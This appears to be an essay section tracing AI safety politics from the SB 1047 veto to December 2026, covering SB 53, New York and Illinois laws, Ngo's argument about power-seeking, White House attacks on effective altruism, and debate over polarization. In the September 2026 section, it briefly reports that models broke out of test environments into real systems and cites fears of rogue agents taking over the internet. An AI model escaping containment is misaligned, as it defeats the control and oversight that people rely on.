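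SB 1047 was popular, but few voters were following it, and well-connected companies and investors most likely defeated it with help from real doubts about its design. Alarm about AI led to the bill and shaped the abusive attacks on it, but there is no good evidence that alarm changed Newsom's mind.

### The laws that came afterwards

In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, Ball advised the movement to break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules. He feared that the bill's supporters would instead join unions and campaigners against misinformation in a general war on AI. Alexander was unimpressed by this advice, pointing out that Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably. He doubted that any hidden group of opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version. He was also pleased that socialist magazines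 were warming to a movement they had taken for a tool of the technology companies, though he admitted that the author of one friendly article, Garrison Lovely, was himself an effective altruist.

Ball turned out to be a good guide to what could pass. Newsom asked Li and two other academics to help develop new guardrails, and Wiener used their group's recommendations for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and makes them publish safety reports on their most capable models, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on the worst risks, protection for whistleblowers and plan for a public computing cluster. Developers must still report serious incidents, but normally have 15 days instead of 72 hours.

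Wiener left the strongest provisions of SB 1047 out of SB 53. The new bill does not prohibit companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits. It also omits the Board of Frontier Models and the identity checks at data centres.

Other states have since restored some of what California dropped. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, brings back the 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million if a violation involving a covered model caused harm. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,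 starting in 2028.

The veto set policy back. California got its transparency rules about a year later than it would have under SB 1047, the first compulsory audits will come two years later and in another state, and California still has no equivalent of the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. But Cowen was premature in declaring the movement dead, since three state legislatures passed AI safety laws within two years. He was closer to the truth about Washington, where senators never turned Schumer's roadmap into anything like SB 1047. All three states are governed by Democrats, so their laws are weak evidence that AI safety can win over Republicans.

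### Ngo's argument about power

Two months before the veto, Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) gave an explanation of backlash that did not depend on alarm. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, began by claiming that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers job applicants who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. Any group with goals does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more than most advocacy groups because its members care so much about results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.

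Ngo next claimed that societies defend themselves against people who seek power. Outsiders cannot check whether a group's motives are good, and selfish people give noble reasons too, so it makes sense to look at who would end up in control. He saw this defence in the criticism of billionaire philanthropy, in journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and in the movement for open-source AI. He also expected the struggle to get harder as more people realised that control over AI was worth having, because the AI safety movement would then face opponents who were extremely good at winning such fights.

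He therefore recommended putting legitimacy first, by informing the public and building safeguards against anyone gaining too much power over AI. He also recommended caring less about whether officials already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, since competent people would grow worried as the evidence came in. He later warned that people who believe it is their job to ensure that AI goes well are tempted to control others. When others resist, they become more worried and try to exert more control.

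Ngo's explanation fits the events of 2023 better than the theory that alarm was to blame. Bordelon's articles were about fellows, grants and draft legislation, which would have looked suspicious even if Open Philanthropy had been worried about something less dramatic. The explanation also reverses the usual advice. If Ngo is right, talking openly to the public is safer for the movement than quietly placing staff in Senate offices.

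Commenters raised several objections:

- Ngo worked for a company that was seeking far more power than any safety group, and it might benefit if safety advocates became more timid. He added a disclosure, and replied that people already expect companies to seek power.
- He had not shown that AI safety seeks more power than, say, the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo answered that he had said "most" groups rather than all of them, and had given his reasons.
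- The movement is too divided to count as one power-seeker. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting on how little he has in common with the Baptists, when outsiders can barely tell them apart.
- Environmentalists met a backlash because they imposed costs on polluters, and nobody likes new costs.
- The movement should get better at winning power struggles, as one reply to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* proposed.

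The point about costs is the most damaging to Ngo's theory, because it explains the fight over SB 1047 without assuming an instinct against power-seekers. Google and Meta would have resisted expensive duties no matter who proposed them. The theory better explains the critics who had no money at stake, such as the academics who complained about Open Philanthropy's influence.

In a talk he published in March 2025, Ngo said the movement had entered a third wave. It had first worked out its ideas, then built organisations, and was now large enough to affect national politics, where it could do serious harm as well as good. He argued, knowing it was controversial, that environmentalists had helped to cause climate change by blocking nuclear power. He warned that AI safety might do similar harm by centralising control over AI or by burdening safety work with paperwork. He wanted people to study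 the deep forces that drive politics over decades, an approach he called sociopolitical thinking, and to earn trust by doing the right things for the right reasons. His own account of those forces, in which technology increasingly rewards talent while bureaucracy spreads, was openly speculative, and he invited the audience to improve on it.

### Could AI safety become the new climate change?

Others in the movement drew a different lesson from environmentalism, and returned to the old fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue, as climate policy had in the United States. One proposed remedy was to choose words and outlets carefully. A commenter on one EA-linked forum suggested telling conservatives that "we need to defend our traditional way of being human from AI", and publishing in The Atlantic rather than the left-wing Mother Jones. Another commenter saw promise in populism, since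 distrust of elites now appeals to parts of the right, but worried that it would put liberals off.

A later reviewer of Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought all such advice overestimated what advocates can control. The reviewer argued that Americans are so thoroughly divided into two camps that any issue voters and politicians think about a lot will turn partisan unless the country changes how it elects people. Advocates can't avoid this, because they need some of that attention to get laws passed. The reviewer therefore concluded that the post had been basically irrelevant.

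A commenter who shared this view in 2026 expected AI safety to be partisan by 2028 whatever effective altruists did. The commenter advised delaying public attention to the issue and using "Secret Congress", a nickname for the way American legislators agree on bills across party lines when the public isn't watching. The commenter's example was the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI safety bill whose backers include Obernolte, the Republican who dismissed fears of evil robots in 2024.

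California's experience is discouraging for this plan. SB 1047 had majority support in both parties, but the issue was not salient enough to protect the bill, and low public attention helps lobbyists who have direct access to the governor. Wiener got the narrower SB 53 passed after the very public defeat of SB 1047, so its passage doesn't show that it would have succeeded without the attention the first bill drew. Lovely has since argued that advocates should try to raise the salience of AI.

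## Late 2025 to December 2026: attacks from the White House and a more worried public

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, claimed that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and the groups they fund had set out to frighten them. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had catalogued hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

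The money is real, but Sacks had little evidence that it had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. A 2025 poll by Seismic supports him, since existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. If the donors were trying to shape American opinion, the public's main worries are not the ones they wanted to spread.

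The AI industry was also spending heavily. By April 2026 Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

In 2026 Sacks attacked Humans First, an AI safety group that recruits conservatives and also employs someone to organise the left. He called its work a "censorship power play" and shared an article accusing effective altruists of infiltrating the right. Some of the group's members were effective altruists, but at least one of them was also a conservative and resented the suggestion that his conservatism was fake.

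### Competing answers

The attack on Humans First discouraged people who wanted to win over conservatives. Their case was mainly practical, since Republicans held power and several prominent ones, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, were already worried about AI. Trump had called it "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. But Sacks treated conservative support for AI safety as proof of a plot, so recruiting more conservatives would not necessarily answer his accusation. Others in the movement thought courting the right had been a mistake from the start and wanted an alliance with the left, which was already suspicious of powerful companies. Their critics replied that much of the left thought AI was a scam and would not take its dangers seriously.

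Transformer argued for taking up ordinary concerns such as jobs, surveillance and children's safety. Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, argued that AI safety could never match the industry's money and needed allies with power of their own. He said people who worry about their jobs may believe in "Skynet" too. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a movement for everybody's concerns would end up dropping existential risk, and that policies that draw crowds are often bad. He thought the movement's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could lose both.

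There was also a risk of violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted on the chat server of the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggested that the attack was a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. That is speculation about one man's motives, and many of the people who cheered the attack online seemed to dislike rich executives more than they feared extinction. But safety advocates already knew that careless language could be dangerous. The Center for AI Safety had parted with a new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the words.

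Another group wanted the movement to stay out of causes other than AI safety. They argued that if an astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth spent her evenings tweeting about zoning, people would begin to doubt the asteroid. They accepted that AI safety has to fight over chips, licences and treaties, but thought its leaders should keep their opinions on immigration and the Middle East to themselves. The advice is easy to follow, but it offers limited protection. Its supporters admit that the fossil fuel industry spent decades teaching conservatives to see climate change as a left-wing cause, and an industry with enough money could do the same to AI safety even if its leaders never discussed other issues.

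### September 2026

The movement soon lost control of how much attention AI safety received. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

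Coxon was hard to dismiss as financially motivated because he had given up his equity in Anthropic to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

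On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, under his plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that Amodei asked other companies to do the same. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's head of public policy also asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models.

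Elon Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, and Altman soon afterwards. By evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had called its direction correct. But Sacks, with the midterm elections 51 days away, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the essay was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

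Trump answered on Monday the 14th with six posts on Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam". He described opponents of AI and data centres as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump assured the audience that the robots would not be taking over.

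Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). Politicians were now dividing along party lines, as many in the movement had long feared.

Early that week a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By the 17th, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A White House memo accused them of preferring "shrimp over families", a jibe at their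 interest in animal welfare.

### The administration's argument

The argument behind the insults was about China. Trump said that America was winning the AI race and that slowing down would throw the lead away, and he called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history. Sacks had been making a similar case for months. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned against treating AI models like drugs that need a regulator's approval. In July, after a strong showing by the Chinese model Kimi K3, he wrote that "permissionless innovation" had won America the internet and could win it AI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), though he accepted that some risks needed "targeted" measures.

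Amodei did not dispute the danger of falling behind. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Sacks's own estimate of the lead allows a slowdown of several months, and Anthropic wanted to protect the lead by stopping sales of the most advanced chips to China. The dispute is therefore partly about whether anyone can measure the lead well enough to slow down safely, and whether China would ever agree to slow down too. Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI, but did not say where.

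Trump and his allies were less consistent about the companies' motives, because they disagreed about whether regulation would hurt the companies or help them. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would seek regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic.

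Trump's posts are stronger evidence that alarm provokes hostility than anything that happened over SB 1047. He attacked the warnings themselves, two days after the most prominent ones, and he attacked Amodei by name. But the administration had opposed AI regulation long before Coxon resigned, and Sacks's complaint about doomers was already ten months old. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought the new element was that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Alarm made an already hostile administration more vocal and gave it a person to attack.

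Effective altruism was a convenient target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found 70% of effective altruists lean left, and critics circulated some members' views on open borders and gender. It was also a slightly odd target, because Musk and Altman, who don't speak for EA, had just endorsed Amodei's call.

### Who was attacking?

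*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston 2026) is the most detailed study of the online attacks. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

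Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included accounts of people connected with Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Alliance for the Future, which had opposed SB 1047, was also among them. He concluded that the critics' favourite accusation, that a well-funded campaign was manufacturing opinion, applied equally to the critics.

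Johnston may be right, but his method can't prove it. He is an AI safety advocate, and his figures don't measure what share of all sceptics have a financial interest, because he found the accounts by searching for the attacks. A thread with 173 million views would have prompted more tweets of every kind about AI safety, including friendly ones. People at Andreessen Horowitz could also have posted the same arguments in the same week because they agree with each other, without anyone organising them. Johnston reports heavy posting by critics with no known industry ties, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, as well as a few people on the left who think talk of catastrophe is industry hype.

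Judging by the timing, Coxon and Amodei probably set off the wave of hostility. The affiliations suggest that groups which already had money, audiences and reasons to oppose regulation then made it much bigger. Organised opposition makes the hostility look more widespread than it is, but it does not rule out a backlash.

### What the public thought

The public seems to have moved in the opposite direction from the White House. On 23 September, Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. She presented this as a sign that fear had grown since the administration began its campaign, but a single poll cannot show a rise. According to Johnston, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that the salience of AI had increased more in one week that September than in the previous year.

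Politico's finding that 63% of Americans see such a risk is consistent with Seismic's poll a year earlier, in which existential risk came last, because the questions differed. Someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about losing a job next spring. The Politico figure shows that most people do not find the warnings absurd, which matters for a president who calls them a hoax, but it doesn't show that people will vote on the issue.

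Evidence about party is weaker. In May, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of MAGA, Trump's political movement, favoured regulating AI. Four months later, Trump told his supporters that the danger was a hoax, and Republicans may since have come to agree with him. A good test would show extinction warnings to some voters and not to others, then compare how Republicans and Democrats respond. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments on such warnings, but to test a different complaint, that the warnings distract people from AI's present harms.

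None of these polls measures what people think of effective altruists, so rising concern about AI does not rule out a backlash against the movement. But that concern makes such a backlash less useful to opponents of regulation, who also need voters to reject the policies.

### The movement's responses

Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saw the scrutiny as an opportunity. In an AFP report carried by eNCA in November, he said that people were now curious about EA and that the movement should open up rather than retreat. He said EA was "on an up" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October. That attendance suggests the attacks had not frightened members away as FTX had, but it is a poor measure of EA's reputation, since people who have come to dislike EA don't attend its conferences.

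Abi Olvera, a former diplomat and long-standing effective altruist, was more frustrated. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), she complained that people were judging EA by its loudest minority, those who think AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity. She wrote that EA's charities have saved about 340,000 lives, and that most people she knows in AI safety work on dull, specific problems such as chips and cybersecurity. After many conversations, she suspected that more of the loud minority privately see a smaller chance of extinction but express certainty to spur people into action. She believed that much of the AI safety field finds this neither grounded nor honest.

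If Olvera is right about the exaggeration, that's a good reason to stop exaggerating, whatever the White House thinks. But her suspicion rests on private conversations, and a researcher who had just left Anthropic started the events of September, not the loud minority. The heads of the leading AI companies followed. Trump singled out Amodei, who wants to keep building advanced AI, but more slowly. Persuading the gloomiest effective altruists to speak more carefully would not have prevented that quarrel.

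In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a short post of 30 November, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued that when a cause is popular and salient, support from partisans makes them look better and doesn't harm the cause. He wanted advocates to recruit anyone with a large audience, left or right, and to make AI so salient that Trump would have to respond. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to pass laws quietly while the public isn't watching.

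He gave four examples, and they vary in quality:

- Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce Democratic criticism. But financial markets disliked the tariffs too, whereas investors would probably dislike a slowdown in AI. Lovely concedes that it will be very hard to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.
- Trump also backed down over his deployment of federal agents to Minneapolis. This is a better parallel, because no stock market boom depended on the policy. It shows that partisan criticism need not prevent a retreat, though not that the criticism caused it.
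- Republican attacks on President Biden's handling of the border did not make him want a looser one. The attacks worked because voters already disliked the policy, which supports Lovely's point about popularity.
- When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, a type of surveillance camera, many right-wing users of X wrote that they disliked him but agreed. This is the only example about how partisans react to a cause when an opponent adopts it. People who reply on X are not typical voters, though, and MPR News was already carrying a report of opposition to the cameras from across the political spectrum.

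In the first three examples, a president gave way, or held firm, on a policy most voters disliked. Lovely can fairly say that leaving AI unregulated is such a policy. But the examples don't show what happens when a party leader tells his own voters that the whole problem is invented, as Trump did with climate change and has now done with AI. Lovely's strategy may still be the best one available, because Trump has already taken a side and silence will not make him neutral. The strategy would be riskier in a country where neither party had taken a side.

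Other critics think EA has been far too gentle with the industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA is also too willing to let machines inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Some safety researchers share part of this unease. Daniel Filan, who works at METR, said in an earlier survey that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Quieter warnings would not satisfy these critics, who want the movement to confront the companies that many of its members work for.
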